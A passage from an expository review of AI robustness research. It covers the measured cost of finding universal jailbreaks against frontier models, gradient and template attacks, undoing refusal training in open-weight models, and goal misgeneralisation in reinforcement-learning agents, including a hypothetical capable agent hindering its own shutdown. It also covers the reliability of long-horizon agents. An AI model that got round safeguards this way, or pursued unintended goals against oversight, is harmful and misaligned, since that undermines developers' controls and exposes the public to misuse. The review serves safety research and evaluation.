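An attack counts towards these totals if it was universal in at least one domain. On Grok 4.5, 6% of the random attacks and 77% of the expert's attacks qualified, compared with 2% and 46% on Gemini 3.1 Pro. The expert mostly made better use of weaknesses that random search had also found. Across the ten combinations of model and domain (two models, five domains), the average success rates of the random and expert attacks were strongly correlated (rank correlation 0.93).

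Without a jailbreak, the four models looked much more alike. The team sent each of the 360 harmful requests ten times with no attack and counted a request as answered if at least one response was clearly harmful. Grok 4.5 answered 15 requests, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol one each, and Claude Fable 5 none. Testing only without jailbreaks would have missed most of the difference between Gemini and GPT-5.6 Sol.

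Robustness also varied by domain. Random search found no universal jailbreak for biology on any of the four models, including the two that did badly in other domains. All four services blocked most plain biological requests before the model produced any text, which suggests that their developers put extra work into this domain. A newer model was not always more robust. The expert's attacks included 10 universal jailbreaks for biology on Grok 4.3 and none on Grok 4.5, but in each of the other four domains they included about as many on Grok 4.5 as on Grok 4.3, or more.

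The counts depend on three automated evaluators, all running on a small OpenAI model, which scored each response for compliance, relevance and harmful content. People checked 600 of the verdicts. The evaluators counted only 2.3% of harmless responses as jailbreaks but missed 23.6% of real jailbreaks. If those misses were spread evenly, an attack would have to work on about 98% of requests to score 75%. So many attacks reached 75% on Grok 4.5 that the misses were probably rarer for the most effective attacks. Even so, the true number of universal jailbreaks is probably higher than the table shows.

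The team did not check whether the harmful answers were correct. The leaderboard also omits false positives. Claude Fable 5's service blocked all 360 plain requests before the model could answer, but there is no figure for how many harmless questions on similar subjects it would block. OpenAI acknowledges in the GPT-5.6 system card that its stricter cyber safeguards can hinder legitimate users.

### What the dollar figures mean

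The $58 and $278 are averages: what the team spent on random attacks divided by the number of universal jailbreaks it found. An attacker needs only one, and ten variants of the same idea give less choice than ten different ideas. Timm and colleagues therefore also estimated what it would cost one attacker to find one universal jailbreak in a single domain:

expected cost = price per attempt × attempts per candidate × candidates tried × correction for near-duplicates

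In this model, the attacker tries each candidate attack on 8 requests and drops it if it works on fewer than half. The attacker then tests the survivors on up to 95 more requests. The total of 103 is enough to distinguish reasonably well between attacks that work 85% and 75% of the time. If one candidate in ten survives the first check, the attacker makes an average of 8 + 0.1 × 95, or about 18, attempts per candidate. Without the first check, every candidate would take 103 attempts.

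The estimated cost of an attack depends heavily on how it is calculated. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI's announcement, gives a figure of $24 for Grok 4.5 in the cyber domain, apparently from the simple average. The estimate is $206 for an attacker who first checks candidates cheaply and $954 for one who skips that step. Under different assumptions about the first check, the median cost across the five domains ranged from $120 to $925 for Grok 4.5 and from $285 to about $3,300 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, but the order of the models never changed. The figures are therefore more useful for comparing models than for predicting what a particular criminal would pay. They also exclude the cost of building FAR.AI's software, which they assume the attacker already has.

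The team found no universal jailbreaks for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, so it could not calculate an average and used a statistical rule instead. If 3 in every 1,000 possible attacks were universal jailbreaks, a random sample of 1,000 would miss all of them about 5% of the time, since 0.997^1000 is about 0.05. A tester who finds none in such a sample can therefore be 95% confident that the true share is below 0.3%. An attacker drawing at random would then need more than 330 candidates on average to find one, and the team estimates that the search would cost more than $14,200 per domain.

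This is a lower bound on the average cost, and a lucky attacker could pay much less. If exactly 0.3% of candidates succeeded, nearly one attacker in ten would succeed within the first 33, for about a tenth of the average price. The bound is $14,200 for every model and domain in which random search found nothing, so it cannot show whether Claude Fable 5 is more robust than GPT-5.6 Sol, or whether either is more robust in biology than Grok 4.5.

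Most importantly, the bound applies only to the kind of attack the team sampled. Every attack was static, meaning that its wording did not depend on the model's responses. Even the follow-up messages came from a fixed script. The team left out dynamic attacks, which adjust each attempt based on earlier responses, because they cost too much to run at this scale. The team notes that dynamic attacks can work particularly well against the most robust models, where static attacks stop making progress. An attacker who uses a better method could pay more or less than $14,200, and the experiment cannot show which.

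The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had already found universal jailbreaks for cyber requests in every round of testing before GPT-5.6 Sol's launch, some of them within hours. Penligent's *GPT-5.6 SOL Jailbreaks and Agentic Cyber Risk*, an article on a security company's website, relays this account from OpenAI's system card. The jailbreaks worked on long tasks in which the model used tools to look for software vulnerabilities and write code to exploit them. OpenAI said it had reproduced and mitigated the attacks AISI reported. FAR.AI tested the model in the week of 13 July, a few days after its release, and found nothing. These results are compatible, since OpenAI had changed the safeguards in between and AISI's experts were free to develop new attacks. They show that withstanding one set of attacks is weak evidence that a model will withstand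 another.

### Measuring effort as computation

Dollar prices change with the market and with each developer's fees. Ehghaghi and colleagues propose counting the arithmetic operations an attack requires instead. A language model with N parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) needs roughly 2NL operations to process L tokens, or fragments of words. Adding up the operations of every model involved puts very different attacks on one scale. One step of an automated search through possible wordings and one prompt sent to the model each count as one attempt, but the search step may require over a hundred times as much computation from the model under attack.

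The measure uses two quantities for each budget of λ attempts. The risk R(λ) is the share of harmful requests for which the attack succeeds within λ attempts, and C(λ) is the average computation the attack has used per request by that point. Plotting R against C shows how risk grows with computation. The curve can be summarised by the computation needed to reach a 50% success rate, which is infinite if the attack never reaches that rate.

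The experiments used small open models with at most 8 billion parameters, 200 harmful requests and up to ten attempts. A template attack put each request into one of eight ready-made disguises. A gradient attack added a short string of tokens and improved it using the model's internal calculations, much as PGD does with pixels. The table gives the results for five models, with computation in trillions of operations:

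| Model | Template attack: success within 10 attempts | Template attack: computation to reach 50% | Gradient attack: success within 10 attempts | Gradient attack: computation to reach 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion parameters | 99% | 8.2 | 99% | 20.0 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion parameters | 94% | 22.8 | 73% | 399.7 |
| Tulu 3 after training on example answers | 50% | 52.4 | 31% | never reached |
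| Tulu 3 after a further stage, preference training | 67% | 40.9 | 52% | 521.2 |
| Tulu 3 after its final stage of training | 90% | 25.7 | 54% | 503.6 |

Making Qwen2.5 larger raised the computation needed for the gradient attack twentyfold, but raised it less than threefold for the template attack. An attacker can choose the attack that needs less computation, so the larger model gained little protection. The increase for the template attack may be understated because Ehghaghi and colleagues include the computation used by an 8-billion-parameter model that judges each response. By their formula and averages, the judge uses over a hundred times as much computation as the smallest Qwen2.5 model uses to write the response. This fixed amount hides some of the difference between small and large targets, and an attacker who read the responses personally would not need the judge. The success rates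 are unaffected by the judge's computation, and they also support the conclusion that the larger model gained little protection.

Tulu 3's developers released a copy of the model from each stage of its training, and the copy from the first stage after basic training was the most robust. Later stages, which aimed to make the model more useful, also made it easier to jailbreak. Safety training can have mixed effects. Extra safety training for the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 slightly lowered the template attack's success rate, from 86% to 83%, but raised the gradient attack's from 36% to 67%. Ehghaghi and colleagues suggest that this training used attacks in ordinary language, which look nothing like the strings that a gradient attack produces. Against the safety-trained model, the template attack needed about five times as much computation for the hardest kind of harmful request as for the easiest.

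A gradient attack normally requires access to a model's internals, but an attacker can develop the attack on an open model and use it on a closed one. When Ehghaghi and colleagues developed attack strings on the smallest Qwen2.5 model and tried them on an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, the success rate rose quickly to about 15% and then levelled off, so more computation would have helped very little.

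Counting operations works best for automated attacks. It leaves out the skill and time of a person who invents a new approach, which may be the largest part of the effort needed to break a well-defended model. The experiments also included no attacks designed around a particular defence, and it is still unknown whether the same patterns hold for the largest closed models.

### Hours of expert work

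AISI measures that human effort directly, by recording how long its own specialists take. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, compares two leading systems that came out six months apart. An expert needed about 10 minutes to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse in the first system, and more than 7 hours, roughly 40 times as long, in the second. The two jailbreaks worked at similar rates. AISI expects that a novice would take far longer. It found universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested.

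The two times measure slightly different things. In the first test, the expert found and applied an attack that was already public, so the 10 minutes exclude the work of inventing it. In the second, the expert had to develop a new one. The comparison is a good guide to what an attacker faced on each occasion, but a less reliable one to how much stronger the safeguards had become. It also rests on only two systems, although a UK government announcement presents it as an improvement "between model generations". Xander Davies, a researcher at AISI, calls the time to attack a rough metric. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk for FAR.AI, he reports that one model took about 5 hours to jailbreak for biological requests and about 10 minutes for other harmful requests. Recent models from different companies ranged from about 30 minutes to 5 hours.

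Figures from 2026 do not clearly continue the upward trend. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that AISI took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5. The jailbreak worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied, including multi-step tasks. OpenAI then updated its safeguards, but a configuration problem prevented AISI from checking the final version. AISI again needed only hours to develop some of its jailbreaks for GPT-5.6 Sol. These tests covered cyber requests, whereas the increase from 10 minutes to 7 hours was for biology, so the times are not directly comparable.

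AISI found little sign that more capable models are better at resisting attempts to trick them. It compared models' scores on GPQA, a test of difficult science questions, with their resistance to attacks from a public competition. The correlation was positive but weak, with an R² of 0.097, which means that differences in capability account for about a tenth of the differences in resistance. AISI attributes most of the improvement in safeguards to companies' efforts, such as adding separate classifiers that monitor conversations.

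A more capable model can even be easier to attack if its safeguards do not improve with it. If the model understands a language or code that its safety classifier does not, an attacker can use it to hold a conversation that the classifier cannot follow. FAR.AI's results also fit AISI's explanation, since the two companies whose models resisted the attacks had been developing layered safeguards for more than a year.

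### Does "always breakable" mean "no progress"?

AISI broke every system it tested, but one lasted 10 minutes and another lasted 7 hours. Recording only whether each system broke would miss this improvement in safeguards. Security engineers face the same problem with ciphers, nearly all of which someone could break by trying every possible key. They judge a cipher by its work factor, the effort needed to break it, and accept it if no realistic attacker could manage that effort. Ehghaghi and colleagues want to judge language models the same way, and argue that developers should aim to make attacks too expensive for realistic attackers instead of aiming for perfect robustness.

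Language models are still far less robust than ciphers. Trying every key of a modern cipher would take longer than anyone could wait, while 7 hours is a day's work for one expert. Whether 7 hours is enough protection depends on who wants to attack and how much harm a successful attack would do. A person acting on impulse might give up, but a well-funded group would not. FAR.AI warns that attackers might also switch to a less protected model.

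Reuse makes the pessimistic view more plausible. Once a universal jailbreak is shared, others can use it until the developer blocks it, however hard it was to find. A company that hosts its own model can block it quickly. OpenAI says it reproduces each reported jailbreak, adds a countermeasure and tests again. It also used more than 700,000 GPU hours to search automatically for universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6, but AISI still found some by hand within hours. The effort a developer puts into searching is therefore a poor measure of the effort attackers need.

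Attackers are also improving. Davies says that his team has developed more sophisticated methods each time developers have strengthened their safeguards, and he considers the problem far from solved. If experts took 7 hours to break a system in each of two successive years while their methods improved, the second system would be harder to break. But a developer deciding whether to release a model needs to know how long it would withstand current attackers.

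AISI has seen much less progress in safeguarding open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Someone with a copy of the model can cheaply undo its refusal training and switch off any surrounding classifiers, and the developer cannot fix copies people already have. AISI sees some early promise in removing dangerous material from the training data, so that the model never learns it, but does not yet know how well this works in practice.

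## Capability and goal as two separate scales when an agent's environment changes

An agent can fail in two ways when its environment changes. It may lose its competence, like a delivery robot that drives in circles when it snows, or it may stay competent but pursue the wrong goal, like a robot that drives well in the snow but takes every parcel to the address it used last winter. A count of missed deliveries alone would not distinguish these failures.

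*2-D Robustness* (Mikulik, 2019) proposed two separate scales for an agent's robustness when its environment changes. Capability robustness is how far the agent stays competent, and goal robustness, which Mikulik labels "alignment", is how far it keeps pursuing the intended goal. An agent can lose either or both. Researchers call the failure goal misgeneralisation when an agent stays competent in a new environment but pursues an unintended goal.

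More robust capabilities may not be better, because competence only helps if the goal is right. A single scale cannot show this, since more robustness always looks better on it. Mikulik suggests that for some systems we might prefer total confusion in a new situation to competent pursuit of the wrong objective. A capable enough agent with the wrong objective might, for example, hinder people who try to shut it down. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) argue similarly in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* that an incompetent agent can cause only accidents, while a competent one can use its abilities to bring about arbitrarily bad outcomes.

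A capability failure can do more harm than a goal failure. A self-driving car that loses its competence on a motorway can kill people, whereas a game-playing program that pursues the wrong goal and runs past a coin harms nobody. But goal failures can become more harmful as abilities grow, because a more able agent can do more in pursuit of a wrong goal. In the discussion under *2-D Robustness*, one commenter predicts that capability failures might disappear as models get larger while goal failures get worse, but offers no data.

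### Coins, cheese and keys

Langosco and colleagues ran the first experiments to demonstrate goal misgeneralisation. They used reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and training strengthens those that lead to reward. One test used CoinRun, a simple video game in which the agent starts at the left of a level, avoids enemies and obstacles, and earns 10 points for reaching a coin. In training, the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall. The agent trained on 100,000 computer-generated levels and learned to reach the end reliably.

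The researchers then put the coin in random places. The agent still avoided the obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. In training, "get the coin" and "go right" had always earned the same reward, and "go right" was apparently easier to learn.

To see how consistent the failure was, Langosco and colleagues trained a series of agents, varying the share of training levels that had a randomly placed coin. They separately measured capability failures, in which the agent died or got stuck, on levels like those in training, and goal failures, in which it missed the coin but reached the end, on levels with random coins. Goal failures fell sharply when just 2% of the training levels had a randomly placed coin, and fell further as that share grew. Changing the training levels could therefore raise goal robustness by degrees.

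In the 2% case, an agent that always ran right would have missed at most 2% of the coins in training, and even this small loss changed much of what the agents learned. But these agents had practised on some levels like those in the test, so they faced a milder shift than an agent that had never seen a misplaced coin.

An agent that ignores coins will still sometimes bump into one. Langosco and colleagues estimated how often this happens by treating the coin as invisible. Agents trained only with coins at the far end of the level missed the coin somewhat less often than this estimate implied, which might mean that they had learned a weak tendency to go for it. *CoinRun* (2023), a follow-up study, found a small advantage for its own standard agent, but suggests that the agent may simply have learned to avoid monsters, lava and getting stuck. It also reports that an agent trained with a different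 algorithm did learn to go for the coin. That agent kept learning in the new levels, though it received no information about reward there.

Varying the coin's position within a small area can also help. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, repeated the CoinRun experiment and found that an agent trained with coins spread over the rightmost 20% of the level then found coins anywhere. The agents that Langosco and colleagues trained to find cheese in a maze needed more variety. When the cheese was always in the top right corner, agents learned to go to the corner. Agents trained with the cheese spread over a larger area were better at finding it elsewhere, but they still relied on location unless the area was quite large. A developer can't assume that the amount of variety that was enough in one game will be enough in another.

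Sometimes the training data do not even indicate which goal is right. Langosco and colleagues trained another maze agent to reach a yellow diagonal line, then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. It chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials, excluding those in which it had to cross the red line to reach the gem. Whether this was a failure depends on whether the developers wanted the agent to seek lines or yellow objects, which the training reward did not distinguish.

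In a game called Keys and Chests, the wrong goal, collecting keys, fitted the training data only roughly. The agent explores a maze and collects keys, each of which opens one chest, but only opening chests earns a reward. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so nearly every key was worth collecting. In the test the ratio was reversed, so half the keys were useless. The agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest. Occasionally it spent the rest of the episode trying to collect the pictures of its keys that the game displays in a corner of the screen. Its average reward was much lower than in training, but it still opened some chests, and a single label of "right goal" or "wrong goal" would leave out this partial success.

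*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) explains why some levels of this game hardly reveal the problem. It compares the true goal with a rival goal that also rewards picking up keys. In a level with 3 keys and 10 chests, an agent with the rival goal collects keys a little too early but still opens chests, so it scores close to the best possible. In a level with 10 keys and 3 chests, it makes long detours for spare keys and opens the chests late. Only levels of the second kind do much to steer training towards the true goal.

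An agent may not even have a single learned goal. The agents in these games had two parts, an actor that chooses moves and a critic that estimates how much reward will follow. In CoinRun, the critic gave high values to positions at the end of the level, and a visible coin made no discernible difference. When Langosco and colleagues made the end wall permeable, the critic's estimate was highest just before the agent passed through it, but the actor kept moving right and went through all 114 times it reached the wall. The actor had learned to go right and the critic had learned to value the wall, although the developers had rewarded neither.

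### Whether behaviour can separate goals from abilities

Mikulik admitted that there was no obvious way to measure robustness on either scale. A fall in reward measures both kinds of failure together, and separating them requires judging what the agent was trying to do. There is a serious argument that behaviour alone can never support such a judgement.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, split an agent into two parts. A reward function R states what it wants, and a planner p turns wants into actions. Together they produce the policy π, the rule that determines what the agent does in each situation:

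p(R) = π

An observer sees only the agent's policy π. For any policy π and reward function R, some planner maps R to π, since a planner can output π whatever R is. Three explanations therefore predict the same moves from the agent that runs past the coin. It may be competently pursuing the goal of reaching the right-hand end, failing at the goal of getting the coin, or trying to avoid the right-hand end but choosing the worst possible action every time.

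Watching the agent for longer does not help, because the proof already assumes that the observer knows the whole policy. Preferring simple explanations does not help either. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that some absurd pairs are among the simplest, such as an agent that wants nothing and follows π anyway. They also show that reversing both the reward and the planner gives an explanation about as simple as the original. The observer therefore needs an extra assumption, which behaviour alone cannot supply, about how rational the agent is or what it is likely to want.

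One commenter on *2-D Robustness* asked why two scales are better than one if nobody can separate goals from planning. Another replied that the proof rules out only separating them without extra assumptions, and that people have extra information all the time. They can often tell whether a colleague failed through incompetence or because he wanted something else. They can also experiment on a model, for instance by training it a little further or changing its instructions, to see whether it can do the task after all.

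The CoinRun experiments support this reply. The agent could clearly run, jump and avoid enemies, and agents of the same design learned to fetch the coin once a few training levels required it. The test with a permeable wall ruled out one other explanation of what the actor had learned. The result is still ambiguous, because an agent that never needed to notice coins may not have recognised them, which looks as much like a gap in ability as a wrong goal. Someone deciding whether to deploy the agent faces the same problem either way, because it runs competently to the wrong place.

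Langosco and colleagues also quantified the distinction by comparing how probable an observed path would be under two hypotheses. The first is that an agent is heading for some goal, with occasional random moves. The second is that a simple device is following a fixed rule that links what is in front of it to its next move. If the reward is low but the first hypothesis fits better, the failure counts as goal misgeneralisation. They tested this on scripted paths in a 20-by-20 grid. Paths that led efficiently to the wrong square had a 99.99% probability of coming from an agent, the same as successful paths, while the probability for paths that mostly wandered at random was 7%.

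The calculation works because it assumes which goals are possible and how an agent with a given goal would move. Armstrong and Mindermann say this kind of assumption is necessary. Langosco and colleagues acknowledge that sensible assumptions are hard to choose for complicated environments, and that the computation quickly becomes impractical.

### Predicting the goal from the training history

If the goal an agent learns depends on its training, developers might be able to predict it before deployment. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026) tested this with small maze agents. Each training maze contained a goal object with one of three colours and one of four shapes, such as a red cross. Twelve agents trained on a single object, and another 96 trained on one object and then a second, which gave 108 training histories. The researchers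 later added agents that had trained with a distracting object in the maze, bringing the total to 298.

The researchers then placed each agent in mazes with two objects and recorded which it reached first. The objects, which included some new colours and shapes, formed 276 possible pairs. Each agent attempted each pair 100 times, so its preference was measured by how often it reached one object before the other, rather than as a yes-or-no fact.

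The agents chose consistently. Brown and Young gave every object a score for each agent, similar to a chess rating, and used the scores to predict choices not used to calculate them. Excluding near-ties, the scores correctly predicted which object an agent chose more often in 89.7% of cases. Training had not required this consistency, because the agents never had to choose between two rewarded objects.

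The preferences depended on the features themselves and on earlier training. Shape usually counted for more than colour. Crosses had the strongest effect, and black, the colour of the maze walls, had the weakest. An agent trained on one object and then another still tended to pursue features of the first. If the two objects shared a feature, the agent came to value that feature more and learned less about what was new in the second object.

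Brown and Young built a small model to predict these preferences from the training history alone. It gives each object a value v, and the probability that an agent reaches a lone object rather than nothing is

e^v / (1 + e^v)

The model simulates training by raising the value of the goal object to a fixed target. Other objects gain value in proportion to their similarity to the goal. If all values start at zero, the fitted similarities imply that training on a red cross gives a black cross about 69% as much value as the red cross, but a red ring only about 25%. The model also accounts for the weaker learning in a second stage, because a new goal that shares a feature with the old one already has a value close to the target, which leaves less to learn.

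The table compares the model with two simpler versions. The last column leaves out attempts in which the agent reached neither object:

| Information used | Preferred object predicted correctly | Same, counting only attempts that reached an object |
|---|---|---|
| All training stages, in order | 87.7% | 79.0% |
| All training stages, order ignored | 87.1% | 78.6% |
| Last training stage only | 77.3% | 71.7% |

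Knowing the earlier stage helped a good deal, but knowing the order of the stages added less than one percentage point. Order clearly mattered in particular cases, so the model may not capture its effects well.

These percentages come from the same agents that Brown and Young used to fit the model, so they could make the model look more accurate than it is. But when they tested it on agents left out of the fitting, its prediction error rose only from 0.151 to 0.153. Guessing that all outcomes are equally likely gives an error of 0.368. A version fitted only to agents with one training stage also predicted outcomes for agents with two stages much better than guessing did.

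Brown and Young tested one kind of network, one training algorithm and one type of maze, and they trained each agent only once. They hope to understand language models, which also go through several stages of training, but their results do not yet show that the same regularities hold in those models. Even in the mazes, a developer relying on their model would be wrong about roughly one preference in five by the stricter count.

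### What competence across many shifts requires

Capability robustness has a mathematical theory of its own. Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, ask what an agent must know in order to do well under a wide range of changes. They measure its performance by regret, the difference between the best achievable average score and the agent's own:

δ = E[U under the best policy] − E[U under the agent's policy]

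Here U is the utility, or score, and E is the average over what might happen. According to the theorem, if an agent's regret stays below δ under every shift in a large set, anyone who knows its choices under all those shifts can work out an approximate causal model of its environment. This model specifies which variables affect which others, and with what probabilities. The error in each probability is at most γ(δ), which is zero for a perfect agent (δ = 0) and grows in proportion to δ when δ is small. If the agent is less robust, the model may also miss weak causal links.

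The proof works by finding the points at which the agent changes its mind. Suppose, as an invented example, that a program decides whether to flag patients for an infection. Flagging an infected patient earns 3 points, flagging a healthy one costs 1 point, and not flagging earns nothing. Testers want to know what the program has learned about the infection rate q among vaccinated people. They describe a ward where a share p of patients is certainly infected and everyone else is vaccinated. Flagging everyone then earns an average of

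3p + (1 − p)(4q − 1)

A perfect program starts flagging when this rises above zero. If it switches at p = 1/6, we can infer that the infection rate, q, is 10% without the program reporting it. A program with a regret of up to 0.1 points might switch a little too early or too late, so the same switching point would show only that q is between 7% and 13%. Halving the permitted regret would halve that range.

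Richens and Everitt also prove the converse, that an approximate causal model is enough to find policies with low regret, and that the regret grows in proportion to the model's error. Together, the results connect how robust an agent's capability is with how accurate its causal model is.

The theorem depends on several assumptions:

- The agent's utility function is known and does not change.
- The agent stays within the regret limit for all local shifts, which change a variable without reference to the others, and for all random mixtures of such shifts.
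- The best policy depends on the environment, so that adapting to a shift actually matters.
- The agent's decision does not affect the parts of the environment that determine its score.

The result also holds only for "almost all" environments, because in a few finely balanced ones a variable can change without affecting the best choice. The theorem assumes the agent is told which shift has occurred. This makes the theorem stronger, because adapting to an unknown shift is harder and requires at least the same knowledge.

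The last assumption on the list excludes CoinRun, where every move changes what happens next. Richens and Everitt expect the result to extend to such tasks, and the title of a 2025 paper by Ceriscioli and Mohan claims such an extension. The requirement of robustness to every local shift is harder to meet, and no real agent has passed such a test. Richens and Everitt expect agents that withstand fewer shifts to reveal less complete causal knowledge. The theorem concerns the information in an agent's choices and does not show that a network stores a causal model in a form engineers could find and read.

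The theorem's most important assumption for the two scales is that the goal is fixed, which leaves open whether training produced the intended goal. A causal model describes how the environment works, and an agent can use the same model to pursue any goal defined on that environment. An agent can therefore have high capability robustness whether its goal is good or bad.

### When the training data fit two goals

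*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) addresses that gap. It calls a training environment ambiguous between two goals, U and Ũ, if the same policies are best for both goals under every condition used in training. The goals diverge substantially if, under some other condition, every policy that is best for Ũ does very badly on U. In CoinRun, "get the coin" and "reach the end" fit both definitions if the coin is always at the end during training.

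Their lemma concerns a training method that might produce any agent that performs optimally in training. If the training environment does not distinguish the intended goal from a substantially different one, the method may produce an agent that pursues the wrong goal in new conditions. This is because an agent with the wrong goal can also perform optimally throughout training. Better training performance cannot solve the problem, because the performance is already optimal.

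The lemma does not give the probability that this will happen. Real training methods favour some solutions over others, such as shape over colour in Brown and Young's mazes. When the data fit two goals, these tendencies determine which one the agent learns, and it may happen to be the intended one. A developer who understood the tendencies well enough could predict the result, but could not infer it from good behaviour in training.

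The definition of ambiguity is also all-or-nothing, but the experimental results varied by degree. A single training level with a misplaced coin makes the best policies for the two CoinRun goals differ, so the lemma no longer applies. Yet agents trained with a few such levels still missed some coins, and the maze agent kept heading for the corner after that was no longer a perfect strategy. How often the two goals require different actions in training, and how much reward is at stake when they do, affect which goal the agent learns.

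Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), cited by Friedl and colleagues, derive bounds on an agent's behaviour in new conditions without assuming that its goal is exactly the intended one. The bounds require the agent's actual goal and the intended goal to stay statistically correlated after the shift. Moving the coin in CoinRun weakens that correlation.

Developers can reduce ambiguity by adding training situations in which the goals lead to different actions, provided they have thought of the rival goal and can tell which action is right. Friedl and colleagues give an example in which developers can't tell which action is right. A model learns to judge whether computer code is correct, using labels from a human engineer, and every label in training is accurate. The model might learn to report whether the code is correct or to predict what the engineer would say. These goals would lead to different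 answers only on code the engineer misjudges, and the engineer's labels for that code would be wrong.

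## How language-model agents keep to a task over long runs

An agent may take hundreds of steps to repair a program or settle a customer's complaint, and each step is another chance to go wrong. In the simplest model, every step succeeds with probability p, errors are independent and one error ruins the run. The chance that all n steps succeed is then

p^n

If each step succeeds independently and any failure ends the run, an agent with a 99% chance of success per step then completes a 100-step task 37% of the time. With a 99.9% chance per step, it completes the same task 90% of the time, but a 1,000-step task only 37% of the time. Under these assumptions, a task ten times as long requires an error rate about ten times lower for the same chance of success.

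Agents can notice and repair many of their errors. If an agent goes wrong on 1% of steps but repairs nine errors in ten, only 0.1% of steps do lasting damage, and it completes a 100-step task 90% of the time, compared with 37% without repairs. Some errors can't be repaired, such as deleting a database that has no backup.

Errors also cluster. Qi and colleagues warn that a minor error early in a run can lead to actions with serious effects, because later steps build on it. Suppose 100 runs of 100 steps contain 100 errors in total. Independent errors would spoil about 63 runs, while errors in bursts of ten would spoil only about 10, though each of those runs would fail much more badly. The error rate per step is 1% in both cases, so it isn't enough to predict how many runs will succeed.

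A test by AISI suggests that agents can complete long tasks by recovering from failed steps. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes a simulated company network in which models had to gain administrative control of the research department's systems, with no guidance beyond that objective. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that ran to completion, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. The median run took 15.4 hours for GPT-6.2 Astra and 42.6 hours for GPT-6 Astra. Both models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and repaired their own tools, so many of their steps presumably failed without ruining the run.

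The network had no human defenders, and a configuration mistake let the models start with more access than AISI intended. Every run used the same network, and even there, a model with a true success rate of 78% would complete 12 runs in a row about 5% of the time.

### 50% and 80% time horizons

Time horizons offer another way to check the simple model. METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, measures the length of a task by how long a skilled person needs for it. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, and its 80% horizon is the length it completes four times in five. If the risk of failure is a constant λ per minute of task length, the chance of completing a task of t minutes is e^(−λt). The two horizons are then

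50% horizon = ln(2)/λ ≈ 0.693/λ

80% horizon = ln(1.25)/λ ≈ 0.223/λ

The 80% horizon should therefore be about 0.32 of the 50% horizon, whatever λ is. On METR's original set of tasks, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes, a ratio of about 0.09.

The model's success rate was 80% on 27-minute tasks and 50% on tasks of 4 hours 49 minutes. If its risk of failure per minute were constant, the 80% rate on the shorter tasks would imply a 9% rate on the longer ones, and the 50% rate on the longer tasks would imply a 94% rate on the shorter ones. Its success rate therefore fell much more slowly with task length than a constant risk predicts.

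One possible explanation is that most failures happen early, for example because the model misunderstands the task, and a run that starts well tends to end well. Another is that tasks of the same length vary in difficulty, so the model almost always solves some and almost never solves others. The time a person needs for a task is also an imperfect measure of how many steps an agent takes. We cannot tell from one model's ratio which explanation is right, but the ratio shows that extrapolating from a 50% horizon is dangerous. Somebody who needed 80% success and assumed a constant risk of failure would have expected Claude Opus 4.5 to manage tasks of about 93 minutes, more than three times the measured figure.

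*Beyond pass@1* (2026) objects that time horizons do not measure how results vary when a model repeats the same task. A model with a 50% success rate on two-hour tasks may follow a consistent strategy, or it may succeed fully on some runs and fail catastrophically on others.

### Success on every one of k trials

Repeated trials can show whether an agent succeeds consistently or only some of the time. *τ-bench* (2024), a benchmark in which agents deal with simulated customers, introduced pass^k, the chance that an agent succeeds on all of k trials of the same task, averaged over tasks. The older measure, pass@k, is the chance that at least one of the k trials succeeds, which is useful in programming when automatic tests can pick out the attempt that works. Customer service needs the stricter measure because a customer whose refund goes wrong doesn't benefit from other attempts that would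 have succeeded.

Two invented agents with the same average success can differ greatly on both measures:

| Agent | Average success | pass^8 | pass@8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Succeeds 80% of the time on every task | 80% | 17% | almost 100% |
| Always succeeds on 80% of tasks, never on the rest | 80% | 80% | 80% |

To estimate pass^k for one task, testers run it n times and count the successes, c. The estimate is the share of all possible groups of k trials that contain only successes:

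C(c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k trials from n. If an agent succeeds on 6 of 8 trials, 15 of the 28 possible pairs contain two successes, so pass^2 is about 54%. The agent's average success rate is 75%.

On τ-bench's shop tasks, OpenAI's 2024 model GPT-4o succeeded 61% of the time on one trial, but only 25% of the time on all eight trials. If it had the same 61% chance on every task, it would succeed eight times in a row only 2% of the time, so it must have solved some of the tasks almost every time.

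The formula pass^k = (pass^1)^k holds only if trials are independent and equally likely to succeed. *ReliabilityBench* (2026) notes that links between runs often make the formula fail. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) gives shared prompts, stored data and task difficulty as examples, and treats a large departure from the formula as a warning not to count repeated runs as independent evidence. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) points out that each trial must also leave the outside world unchanged for the next. For example, if an agent books the last seat on a flight in one trial, the next trial is harder.

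Recent models are still inconsistent. *DMAIC-Bench* (2026) gave agents three attempts at each of its multi-stage analytical tasks. On one group of 48 tasks, GLM-5.3-Flash succeeded on all three attempts for 31% of tasks, on one or two attempts for 23%, and on none for 46%. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) uses the same three categories. Retrying can help with tasks in the second category if someone can recognise a correct result, but it is unlikely to help with those in the third. On one type of task in *DMAIC-Bench*, 11 of 13 agents solved no task on all three attempts.

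### Four parts of agent reliability

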